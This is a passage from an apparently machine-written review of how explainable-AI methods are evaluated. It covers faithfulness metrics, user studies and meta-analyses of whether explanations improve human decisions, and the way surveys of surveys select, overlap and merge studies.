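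On the third reading, a developer should choose the score that matches the intended use and justify the choice. They need something like comprehensiveness to find out whether deleting the source tag from a horse photograph would change the label, and something closer to sufficiency to find out whether a tag could produce the label "horse" on other pictures. The intended use will not always settle every choice, as Shanklin and colleagues found for notices that tell people why a lender refused them credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree, which is sensible on any of the three readings, especially when a method has no single intended use.

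### Evaluation cards

Gipiškis and Kurasova (May 2026) proposed in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* that every paper introducing a metric should include a standard form, modelled on the model cards that describe a model's performance and intended uses. They concluded from eleven surveys that papers often don't state which property a metric targets, where its results are valid or how it relates to other metrics. They also cited a finding that different papers use the same name for different metrics, as happened with sufficiency.

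The card has twelve fields, where authors state the target property, the assumptions, the evidence that the metric works, the known failures, and how a method could get a good score without being any better. They also say which property should take priority if the metric conflicts with another. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting with workshops and adding the card to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences already use. They acknowledge that the card won't settle what explanations should achieve, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another.

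Several of these fields would have exposed the problems described above, such as the edge detector's success when the least important pixels were removed first. But no field records whether higher or lower scores are better, and the completed example, for the area under the deletion curve, gets this wrong. A lower area is better. Unnatural images make the output fall early, which lowers the area, but according to the example, a method could get a high score by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. Redundant features keep the output up, which raises the area, but according to the example, they could make the score too low. In the toy model, for instance, the output stays at 0.9 when feature 1 is removed.

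The card also has no separate fields for the formula, the altered inputs, or the rules for judging and combining comparisons. Adding them would make it much easier to tell whether two metrics with the same name are the same test. Later studies would still need to report their own settings, because these can differ from the ones on a card written when the metric was introduced.

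## Whether explanations that score well help people

Papers on explanation methods usually report computed scores and seldom test the explanations with people. This would matter little if the scores predicted how much the explanations help. To find out whether they do, researchers have to score a set of explanations and measure how much those same explanations help people.

### Heatmap scores and people's performance

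Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and asked them to predict an image classifier's outputs. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. One comparison group never saw heatmaps. Another saw heatmaps of visually striking areas, computed without the classifier, in case seeing any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

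A method's utility is the accuracy of its group divided by the accuracy of the group without heatmaps, averaged over the three rounds. Bold figures mark methods that were significantly better than having no heatmap.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
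| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Striking areas, no classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In one test, people predicted the outputs of a husky classifier that relied on the background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues built. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 84% of its outputs correctly, compared with 63% for people without heatmaps. Another test used leaves from two plant families that differ in details such as their veins and edges. A third used pictures of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier got wrong. No explanation method helped people predict its outputs on the fox pictures.

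Colin and colleagues compared utility with the deletion score, which measures how quickly the output falls as pixels are removed. They found at most a weak relationship, possibly with better deletion scores going with lower utility. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods included some of those with the best deletion scores. Six methods per task are too few to establish that faithful heatmaps are less useful. Deletion is also only one of many faithfulness metrics, and these disagree with each other, so another might predict usefulness better.

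The heatmaps seemed to help less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A heatmap can show that a classifier uses a fox's ears, but not whether it responds to long ears or pointed ones. If that is why the heatmaps didn't help with the foxes, a perfectly faithful heatmap wouldn't have helped either.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested people on a more practical task. They showed 320 lay people an image with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people also saw a heatmap, either from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small areas that best support the label. Others saw either a heatmap of the most conspicuous object, computed without the classifier, or the three most similar training images with the same label. The classifier had labeled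 a third of the test images correctly and a third incorrectly, and the researchers had altered the rest to fool it.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on everyday images | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

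On dog breeds, people who saw extremal perturbation or similar images did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation. But the result depends on the mix of images. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, similar images gave the best result on dogs, at 82.9%. Most explanations made people more likely to accept the label, which helps when most labels are right.

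Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy on each image with three scores for how well the heatmap overlapped a box that people had drawn around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on everyday images. On dog images, and for extremal perturbation on both kinds of image, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Overlap measures plausibility, so these results are not evidence about faithfulness scores. The correlations also cover only images with correct labels, where the right answer was always "yes", so they cannot show whether a high overlap helps people catch mistakes.

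Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, collected people's opinions instead of measuring their performance. They asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals, for models that classify mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, on qualities such as plausibility and satisfaction. Only one of seven computed metrics correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. That metric compares the altered case's distance from known cases of the predicted class with its distance from other classes. The other six correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1. One metric, the diversity of the changed features, correlated with the ratings in opposite directions for mushrooms and obesity.

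Liedeker and colleagues also trained models to predict the ratings from a combination of metrics, but most did worse than guessing the average rating. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. But a metric that correlated that strongly with the ratings would have been a convincing substitute for asking people, and no metric came close on all three datasets.

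### How a meta-analysis pools experiments

Whether explanations help at all is a separate question, and many more experiments address it. Their results are hard to compare directly, because one might measure correct diagnoses and another the detection of fake reviews. A meta-analysis therefore converts each result into a standardised effect size:

effect size = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of individual scores.

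Most of the analyses below use Hedges' *g*, which adds a correction for small samples.

Suppose study A has 100 people in each group. Average accuracy is 66% with explanations and 60% without, and the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, so the effect size is 6/15 = 0.4. Study B has 400 people in each group and finds no difference, so its effect size is 0. For small effects, the variance in the effect size due to chance is about 2 divided by the number of people per group, which gives 0.02 for A and 0.005 for B.

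If both studies measured the same true effect, the best average would weight each by 1 divided by its variance. A would get a weight of 50 and B a weight of 200, for an average of (50 × 0.4 + 200 × 0)/250 = 0.08. But the studies differ by more than chance would usually produce. Multiplying each weight by the squared distance from the average and adding up gives

*Q* = 50 × 0.32² + 200 × 0.08² = 6.4,

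whereas chance alone would give about 1 for two studies. The statistic *I*² estimates how much of the variation chance does not explain, here (6.4 − 1)/6.4 = 84%. Researchers call this extra variation heterogeneity.

Random-effects pooling allows the true effect to differ from study to study. In this example, a standard formula gives a variance of about 0.07 for the true effects. Adding that to each study's own variance makes the weights much more equal, at 11.4 and 13.8, and raises the average to 0.18. The 95% confidence interval widens from [−0.04, 0.20] to [−0.21, 0.57]. The 0.18 is an estimate of the average true effect, and the effect in a particular hospital or bank could be quite different.

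Pooling results does not correct for badly run experiments, so reviewers also rate each study's risk of bias. For instance, they check whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and reported all their results.

### What explanations add to advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people classified cases with an AI system's advice and an explanation of that advice, and each decision was either right or wrong.

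| Explained advice compared with | Participants | Effect size | 95% interval | *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Unexplained advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

The gain over no help is clear, but it includes the benefit of the advice itself. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, individual accuracy on everyday images had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points without explanations. With that spread, an effect of 0.52 standard deviations would be a gain of about 4 points, and an effect of 0.09 would be a gain of less than 1.

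The small gain is fairly consistent. When Haag removed the five most unusual results from the second comparison, the estimate was 0.10 and *I*² fell to 15%. Removing three unusual results from the comparison with no help lowered the estimate to 0.40 but left *I*² at 84%, so the value of explained advice as a whole varies widely between tasks.

Haag rated the risk of bias as low in 17 studies, moderate ("some concerns") in 12 and high in 4. A common problem was that papers did not explain how they assigned people to groups. The effect of explanations, compared with unexplained advice, was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in the moderate ones and 0.28 in the high-risk ones, and the differences were statistically significant. Excluding the high-risk studies barely changes the pooled effect, which becomes 0.07, but it is no longer distinguishable from zero (interval −0.01 to 0.15). Comparisons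 with no help did not show this pattern.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with unexplained advice, the effect was 0.11 for attributions (0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for examples (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). With intervals this wide, one type could still be noticeably better than another. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the type. Counterfactuals, for example, might help someone explore a problem but distract them in a quick classification task.

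Earlier analyses found much the same with less data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered nine articles and found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) covered 14 and estimated an effect of 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18, and adding more studies has made the estimate more precise but no larger.

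### Feedback and generative AI

A person with an AI adviser can do better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (effect size −0.23). In one set of experiments they cite, accuracy at detecting fake hotel reviews was about 55% for people, 73% for the AI, and 69% for the two together. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

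Neither comparison differed significantly between experiments with and without explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the same data and argue that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people found out the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations but no such feedback, the effect relative to the better of person and AI was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). When they received both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48).

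The figure for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 of the 370 effect sizes, and none of the studies varied feedback while keeping the rest of the experiment the same. Something else about those studies may therefore account for the large difference. The idea is still plausible, since an explanation is easier to use once people have seen which kinds of explanation accompany mistakes. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary only the feedback.

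Most of this evidence is about classifiers and other older systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. As before, people working with AI did better overall than people alone (an effect of 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (−0.35). This time, however, the improvement over people working alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation.

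That result is harder to interpret than Haag's second comparison because the studies it compares may also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues describe it as exploratory. Generative AI may also explain an answer by giving facts or arguments about the problem, which could help people even if they reveal nothing about how the model works. Most of the benefit in Hong and Roth's prediction experiment likewise came from information about the task.

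### Trust in a wrong model

People may be satisfied with an explanation, or trust a system more because of it, without making better decisions. Satisfaction is an opinion of the explanation, and trust is an attitude towards the system. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice, and accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell good advice from bad and follow only the good advice.

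Suppose a person and a model disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. Whether or not the model is right, the person follows its advice in half of the cases at first, and persuasive explanations then raise this to 80%.

| Model is right in | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cases | 50% | 50 | 15 |
| 70 cases | 80% | 62 | 24 |
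| 30 cases | 50% | 50 | 35 |
| 30 cases | 80% | 38 | 56 |

The explanation raises accuracy by 12 percentage points with the better model and lowers it by the same amount with the worse one. The person's trust rises equally in both cases, so both would look like successes on a trust questionnaire. But the person is no better at recognising mistakes in either case, so an experiment that uses only a good model could make a merely persuasive explanation look informative.

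Researchers can detect this by recording people's answers before and after they see the advice. They can then measure how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right reject wrong advice. In the example, the explanation raises the first rate from 50% to 80% and lowers the second from 50% to 20%. Appropriate reliance requires both rates to be high. Final accuracy doesn't separate them, and it also counts cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, so the advice may have had no influence.

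In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a significant but only moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. They conclude that explainability is neither the only nor the main source of trust, and they argue that designers should aim for systems that deserve trust, not just systems that people trust.

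Other experiments suggest that the harm in the example is real. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested a chat assistant that explained an AI system's advice. People with more trust accepted more correct advice but also more incorrect advice. The two effects cancelled out, and trust did not correlate significantly with accuracy in cases where people had first disagreed with the system. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of 68 experiments with heatmaps, reports that heatmaps led people to assume the AI was right and to agree with it even when it was wrong.

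People may benefit more from changes to how they use advice than from explanations of it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, and those that tested attributions or examples generally found no effect on appropriate reliance. Designs that made people think harder before accepting advice, or showed them a second opinion, improved appropriate reliance. However, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, and professionals may respond differently.

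### Explanations for auditing and debugging

A defender of explanation methods could reply that many explanations were never meant to improve everyday decisions. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to discover that a classifier recognised horses by a source tag. The heatmaps served their purpose, even though they would not make anyone better at recognising horses. Haag's meta-analysis cannot show whether explanations help with such work, because it excludes explanations meant for developers and studies in which people predicted a model's outputs.

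Some evidence supports this reply. *How explainable AI affects human performance* finds that heatmaps helped more often in tasks about the AI than in tasks about the images. The largest gain in Colin and colleagues' experiments was also on the husky task, where people had to work out that the classifier relied on the background. But the same review found null results more often than benefits overall, and heatmaps did not always help people recognise whether an AI was using the intended features. The fox pictures tested whether people could understand a classifier's mistakes, which is a large part of debugging, and no heatmap helped.

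The reply also doesn't justify relying on computed scores. The people in Colin and colleagues' experiments were trying to understand a classifier, much as an auditor would, and the deletion score still did not predict which heatmaps would help them. A more direct test would be to plant known flaws in several models and count how many of the flaws auditors find with each explanation method and with no explanation.

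## How surveys of surveys select and combine studies

Researchers often read existing surveys and sort or tally their contents to find out which properties of explanations matter or which metrics to use. Many such surveys exist; *XAIR* (2023), a survey of surveys, covers 227 reviews of explainable AI from 2018 to 2022. The conclusions of this kind of work depend on how researchers search, what they keep and how they combine it.

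### From 250 articles to eleven criteria

Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, looked for criteria that would let researchers compare explanation methods. They searched Scopus, Google Scholar and Web of Science, and added some heavily cited preprints. The keyword "explanation method" gave 138 articles and "trust" gave 112. They read the 250 abstracts and dropped the 214 articles that did not study how to evaluate explanations. Nine of the remaining 36 were surveys. Their reference lists led to three more surveys, and works that cited the surveys led to another three. The total of fifteen matches the paper's abstract and table, although its description of the search once gives fourteen.

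The fifteen works are of very different kinds. One is the paper in which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed their three levels of evaluation, another describes a US research programme and covers 30 articles, and a third covers 739 articles. This report counts each as one survey below.

Löfström and colleagues extracted every evaluation criterion from these surveys, along with its definition, use and any threshold for acceptable quality. They grouped criteria with similar definitions and gave each group its most common name. They left out criteria without a method of measurement, such as the user's curiosity. Of the eleven remaining groups, four concern the model, five the explanation and two the user.

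They then counted how many surveys named each group as important, and concluded that more than half named performance, appropriate trust, explanation satisfaction and fidelity. Their list of sources doesn't quite support this. It includes two works that are not among the fifteen surveys, so the table below gives the counts with and without those two.

| Criterion | Works listed | Among the fifteen surveys |
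|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 12 | 11 |
| Performance of the model | 11 | 10 |
| Explanation satisfaction | 10 | 9 |
| Fairness | 9 | 9 |
| Fidelity | 7 | 7 |
| Privacy | 4 | 4 |
| Reliability | 4 | 4 |
| Identity, separability, novelty, representativeness | 1 each | 1 each |

Fidelity has seven out of fifteen, just under half, so it does not meet the threshold. Fairness meets it with nine but is not one of the four.

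None of the surveys gave a threshold for any criterion. Researchers can compare how much appropriate trust two methods produce, but they have no agreed way to tell whether either produces enough.

Löfström and colleagues recommend appropriate trust as the common measure for comparing methods. They argue that the other user criteria, many of which are subjective, such as satisfaction, all contribute to the user's mental model of the system, and that the quality of that model shows in the user's behavior. In the test they describe, users sort a system's predictions into correct and incorrect ones, and the ideal user gets every one right. This argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on how many surveys mention trust. However, people's ability to spot errors also depends on the task, their expertise and which errors the model makes, so scores are comparable only if the experiments match in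 these respects.

### How far the keyword "trust" shaped the result

A survey that turns up in a search for "trust" will probably discuss trust, and this keyword supplied 45% of the original 250 articles. Löfström and colleagues do not report which keyword led to which survey, but it is possible to work out how large the effect would have to be. Suppose that *k* of the fifteen surveys were there only because of the keyword, and that all *k* named trust. Without them, the share of surveys naming trust would be

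(11 − *k*)/(15 − *k*),

which falls to one half when *k* is 7. The keyword would have to account for nearly half of the collection before trust lost its majority. That could have happened, since the later surveys also came from following up the first nine, but it seems more likely that the keyword exaggerated a real interest in trust than that it created one.

A bigger problem is that the group called "appropriate trust" also includes plain trust, calibrated trust and reliance. A survey therefore counts as support for appropriate trust even if it recommends measuring only how much people trust a system. Yet Löfström and colleagues themselves point out that an explanation method can create high trust but lower appropriate trust. The eleven surveys show wide interest in some kind of trust, but readers can't tell from the table how many recommend appropriate trust.

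They also tried the keywords "evaluation", "evaluation criteria", "metrics" and "taxonomy", but dropped these terms because they returned fewer articles. These look like the most relevant terms for a study of evaluation criteria. Dropping them may have lowered the count for fidelity, because a survey of computed metrics need not mention trust.

### Other searches and ways of combining

Dembinsky and colleagues, by contrast, looked only for metrics that a computer can calculate without human participants. In January 2025, they searched three databases for surveys and reviews and found 732 records, or 673 without duplicates. They read 160 of these in full and kept 6. A manual search added 39 papers, and following up references added 317, for a total of 362.

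The database search thus directly supplied less than 2% of the final collection, while references supplied 88%. Dembinsky and colleagues had expected something like this, because researchers usually introduce a metric in a paper about a new explanation method and have no common vocabulary for it that a search of titles and abstracts could pick up. This is a reason to be wary of any survey of metrics that relies on keywords alone. However, references lead only to earlier papers, and Dembinsky and colleagues did not search for later papers that cited the ones they had.

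They kept a paper only if it proposed a new metric or a new variant of one, which gave them more than 400 metrics. They merged metrics that work in a similar way and measure the same thing into 41 groups, ignoring differences in settings or data. They linked each group to one or more of seven properties. Fidelity, plausibility and continuity have the meanings given earlier, and parsimony is what Nauta and colleagues call compactness. The other three are coverage (the method can explain every output), consistency (repeated runs give stable explanations) and efficiency (the method is fast and works for many kinds of model).

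They leave out some of the twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues use, such as controllability, partly because measuring it requires users. They also reject the version of consistency that requires models with the same outputs to get the same explanations.

Fidelity is the most common target, with 18 groups measuring it directly and 3 partly. Trust is missing from the list because Dembinsky and colleagues excluded evaluations with people. Their review and Löfström and colleagues' survey therefore can't show whether researchers care more about fidelity or trust, because each search favoured one of them from the start.

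For *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2022) looked through the first 300 Google Scholar results for each of their queries, followed up references, and reviewed more than 70 surveys. They describe over 50 of these in detail, chosen partly for citations per year and partly for focus, length and date. They merged the terms into a single taxonomy of explanation methods, with branches for questions such as whether a method needs access to a model's internals. They collected distinctions without counting how many surveys made each one, so a distinction found in only one survey can still be included.

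Saeed and Omlin (2021) used open problems as the unit of analysis in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. They searched eight databases up to February 2021, kept surveys that discussed challenges or research directions, and added eight non-survey papers from reference lists. They sorted the challenges in the resulting 58 papers by theme and by phase of a model's life, and listed the papers in which each one appears.

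*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) compares widely used explanation methods with the law. To find these methods, Sovrano and colleagues took 30 surveys published since 2022 that had at least ten citations or were less than a year old. The surveys cover more than 100 methods, but about 82% of the methods appear in fewer than five surveys and 91% in fewer than ten. Sovrano and colleagues kept only those that appear in at least ten.

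| Survey | Search | Inclusion rule | Unit counted | Way of combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Löfström and colleagues | Three databases, "trust" or "explanation method"; references and citing works | Surveys on evaluating explanations (15) | Surveys that name a criterion | Group by definition, then count |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | Three databases; manual search; references | Papers that propose a computed metric (362) | Papers that propose a metric | Merge by procedure, then link to properties |
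| Schwalbe and Finzel | Google Scholar; references | Relevant surveys, partly by citations (over 50) | Distinctions between methods | Merge into one taxonomy |
| Saeed and Omlin | Eight databases; references | Mostly surveys that discuss challenges (58) | Challenges | Sort by theme and list the papers |
| *XAIR* | Several databases, "review" or "survey" with terms for explainable AI | Reviews that pass a quality check (227) | Reviews and their findings | Sort by stage of software development |
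| Sovrano and colleagues | Google Scholar | Surveys since 2022, usually with ten or more citations (30) | Surveys that cite a method | Keep methods in ten or more surveys |

### Overlap between surveys

When two surveys cover the same papers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In statistical pooling, for example, an experiment with an effect of 0.4 and a variance of 0.02 has a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.68. If three reviews include that experiment and a researcher enters it three times, the variance falls to a third and the interval narrows to 0.24 to 0.56, although nobody has collected new data. Counting the surveys that agree exaggerates independent support in the same way.

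Medical researchers measure this overlap with the corrected covered area. They draw up a table with a row for each distinct study and a column for each review, and mark which reviews include which studies. The umbrella review *Operative Versus Non-Operative Management for Pancreatic Trauma* gives the formula as

(*N* − *r*)/(*rc* − *r*),

where *N* is the number of marks, *r* the number of distinct studies and *c* the number of reviews. Subtracting *r* removes each study's first appearance, so the result is the number of repeats as a share of all possible repeats.

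Löfström and colleagues' fifteen surveys cover 2,750 articles if we add up the totals for each. They did not compare the lists, but point out that the number of distinct articles must lie between 739, the size of the largest survey, and 2,750. With 2,750 distinct articles, the corrected covered area is 0. With 739, it is

(2,750 − 739)/(739 × 15 − 739) = 2,011/10,346 ≈ 19%.

Overlap below 5% is usually considered slight and overlap above 15% very high, so the overlap here could be anything from none to very high. The upper figure also shows a weakness of the formula when reviews differ greatly in size. That figure applies if the largest survey contains every article in the other fourteen. Most people would call this complete overlap, but the formula gives 100% only if every survey covers every article.

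In *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews*, Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues (2025) call the bands arbitrary and show that the measured overlap depends on how researchers build the table. They recalculated the overlap in seven medical overviews under 16 sets of assumptions. For an overview of geriatric assessment, the overlap rose from 5.2% to 18.7% when they considered only reviews with data on the main outcome and allowed for gaps in the table that no review could have filled. Such gaps would also occur among Löfström and colleagues' surveys, which date from 2017 to 2021, because a survey from 2017 cannot include a paper from 2020.

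Even in medicine, where these methods are better established, 44% of 193 overviews from early 2023 did not mention overlap. Bracchiglione and colleagues needed more than a week of full-time work to build the tables for checking overlap in one overview. An overview of pancreatic trauma dealt with overlapping reviews of children by choosing one review for each outcome, usually the one with the most studies, and using the rest only to check the result.

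Overlap among surveys matters less for Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy, because a distinction would appear in it only once even if ten surveys had copied it from one another. Overlap matters most for tallies, such as those by Löfström and colleagues and by Sovrano and colleagues. Löfström and colleagues report that several of the fifteen surveys they reviewed singled out the same five works as significant. Three of those five works are themselves among the fifteen, so some of the surveys evidently drew on others in the set. Two of the fifteen also share authors.

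### Popularity and validity

Vote counting means tallying the studies for and against a claim. These surveys usually count any mention of a criterion as a vote, so an author who lists it in one line influences the total as much as one who has tested it for years. Neither vote is evidence that the criterion measures what it should.

LIME appears in enough surveys to pass Sovrano and colleagues' filter, but they rate it no higher than 3 out of 5 on any of their properties and give it the lowest possible score for stability. Such a filter also favours older methods, which have had more time to appear in surveys.

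In Dembinsky and colleagues' review, the largest of the 41 groups contains 119 papers that evaluate explanations against a supposedly correct answer. That answer is often what people marked as important, so these metrics mostly test plausibility. The group is so large partly because researchers can create a new variant by making a new dataset. Eight groups contain only one paper each, but Dembinsky and colleagues do not conclude that these metrics are unimportant. They left out papers that only reuse a metric, so their counts measure how often researchers invent variants, and a metric that everyone uses unchanged would have a count of one.

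Saeed and Omlin's table has the same limitation when read as a ranking. The need for more formal definitions and measures appears in 23 of their 58 papers, while reproducibility appears in one. That low count does not show that reproducibility is a minor problem, since survey authors may not have looked into it. Saeed and Omlin kept only papers that discuss challenges or research directions, so their data cannot show how many survey authors saw neither.

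### Merging by name, procedure or property

The number of metrics in the field depends on what counts as the same metric. Suppose a reviewer finds these five:

| Name | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keep only the rationale and see whether the output stays the same |
| Sufficiency | Check whether inputs with the same explanation get the same label |
| Fidelity | Remove features, most important first, and record the fall in the output |
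| Faithfulness | As for fidelity |
| Correctness | As for fidelity |

The five metrics become four if merged by name, three if merged by procedure, and one if merged by the property they are meant to measure, which is faithfulness for all five. Merging by name would treat two unrelated tests as one, because both versions of sufficiency described earlier are in use.

The term "consistency" is just as misleading. Löfström and colleagues group it with separability, which requires different cases to get different explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues use it to mean that repeated runs give stable explanations. A method that always returned the same heatmap would be perfectly consistent in their sense but would completely fail separability.

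Because of such choices, the totals in different reviews are hardly comparable. Dembinsky and colleagues list the number of metrics in 30 earlier reviews. A review of cybersecurity alone has 86, while the general review by Nauta and colleagues has 28 because they had already grouped similar metrics. Löfström and colleagues are listed with 10, although they report 11 criteria themselves. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that such counts depend on how the metrics are extracted.

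Merging metrics by procedure is probably safest for someone choosing a metric, but it can still hide disagreement. One of the 41 groups, guided perturbation fidelity, combines 75 papers. As the toy model showed, small differences in how a metric perturbs the input can reverse the ranking of two explanations, so two metrics in the same group may rank explanations differently.

### Which papers count as the field

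Estimates of how often researchers test explanations with people range from never to about a third of the time. Suh and colleagues estimated 0.7% and cite three smaller surveys with quite different results.

| Papers examined | Share tested with people |
|---|---|
| 23 from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI | 0% |
| 25 on explaining reinforcement learning | 32% |
| 312 that introduced an explanation method at major conferences | 22% |
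| 18,254 in Scopus with terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract | 0.7% |

Each row samples from a different set of papers, called its sampling frame. The conference papers all introduced an explanation method, so each had something to test. The Scopus set also includes papers that used explainable AI for another purpose. Suh and colleagues mention research that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries, where experts can check the discovery directly and a broader test with people may be unnecessary. They believe such papers are a small minority, but they did not count them.

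Their search for human evaluations was also narrow. Of the 18,254 papers, they examined only the 253 whose title or abstract had "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list does not include "study" or "participants", so an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 participants", probably the most natural way to describe such work, would be missed unless it also contained a matching phrase. Of the 253 papers, 128 had a human evaluation, 109 had none and 16 were off topic.

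Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search missed nine out of ten human tests, the true share would be only 7%. That is correct, but nothing in their data shows that the search missed no more than that. For the share to be 20%, about one in five of the 18,001 papers they did not examine (about 3,500) would have to contain a human test. Reading a random sample of 300 papers would settle the question. A true share of one in five would produce about 60 papers with human tests, give or take 14, while a share near 0.7% would produce two or three.

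The 0.7% is therefore best read as a lower bound for a very broad set of papers, and the 22% as an estimate for papers that propose methods at leading conferences. Neither figure measures the quality of the tests. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues confirmed, 13 did not report the number of participants, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse alternative.

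### What surveys of surveys can establish

Claims that something exists are the most secure, because one clear example proves them. The literature uses "consistency" in two senses, and this is true however the reviewers searched and however much the surveys overlap. Claims that a metric or a type of explanation exists are secure for the same reason, so a taxonomy or catalogue is more dependable than a ranking.

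Reviewers need a broad search to support a claim that something is missing. Löfström and colleagues found no thresholds for acceptable quality, but they looked at only fifteen surveys, which might have omitted them. Dembinsky and colleagues checked the papers that introduced the metrics and still found few with clear thresholds or benchmarks, which makes the claim of a gap much more credible.

Establishing whether a metric is valid requires experiments. Dembinsky and colleagues did not run any, and they leave it to future work to find out when metrics agree or conflict in practice. A survey could still help if, instead of counting mentions of each metric, it recorded whether anyone has tested the metric on a model with a known answer and what the result was.

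Gaps that a survey finds can also close quickly. When Dembinsky and colleagues searched in January 2025, researchers had applied only two of the 41 groups of metrics to explanations in natural language, although 17 seemed usable. The 2026 tests of whether a language model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's answers came after that search, so the count of two is already out of date.

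## Whether results carry over between kinds of data and fields of use

Researchers designed many explanation metrics for photographs and later applied them to text, tables, graphs and time series. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) could run one such metric on tables only by reshaping each row so that the Quantus software would treat every column as a pixel. Although researchers can usually adapt a formula in this way, a score of 0.8 may mean something different for a table than for a photograph, and the best explanation method for image classifiers may not be the best for loan records.

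### What a feature is and how to remove it

Most faithfulness metrics remove features and record how the output changes. What this involves depends on the data.

| Data | Usual feature | Common way to remove it | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Pixel or patch | Replace it with grey or the average colour | The picture looks unlike the training data |
| Text | Word | Delete it | Without "not", a sentence is still fluent but means the opposite |
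| Tables | Column | Replace the value with the column's mean | The values describe an impossible case |
| Graphs | Node or edge | Cut it out | A molecule falls into two pieces |
| Time series | Moment or interval | Replace it with the average | A flat stretch in a heart trace looks like a missed beat |

Even the same replacement value can mean different things in different kinds of data. In a photograph, 0 usually means black. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) uses temperature maps in which 0 means the average temperature for that place, so setting a point to 0 makes its temperature normal. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input give such a point no importance, even if the network relies on the temperature there being normal. In a table, the mean of a column can be a value that no case has. If 30% of loan applicants rent their homes, the mean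 of the yes-or-no column "rents" is 0.3.

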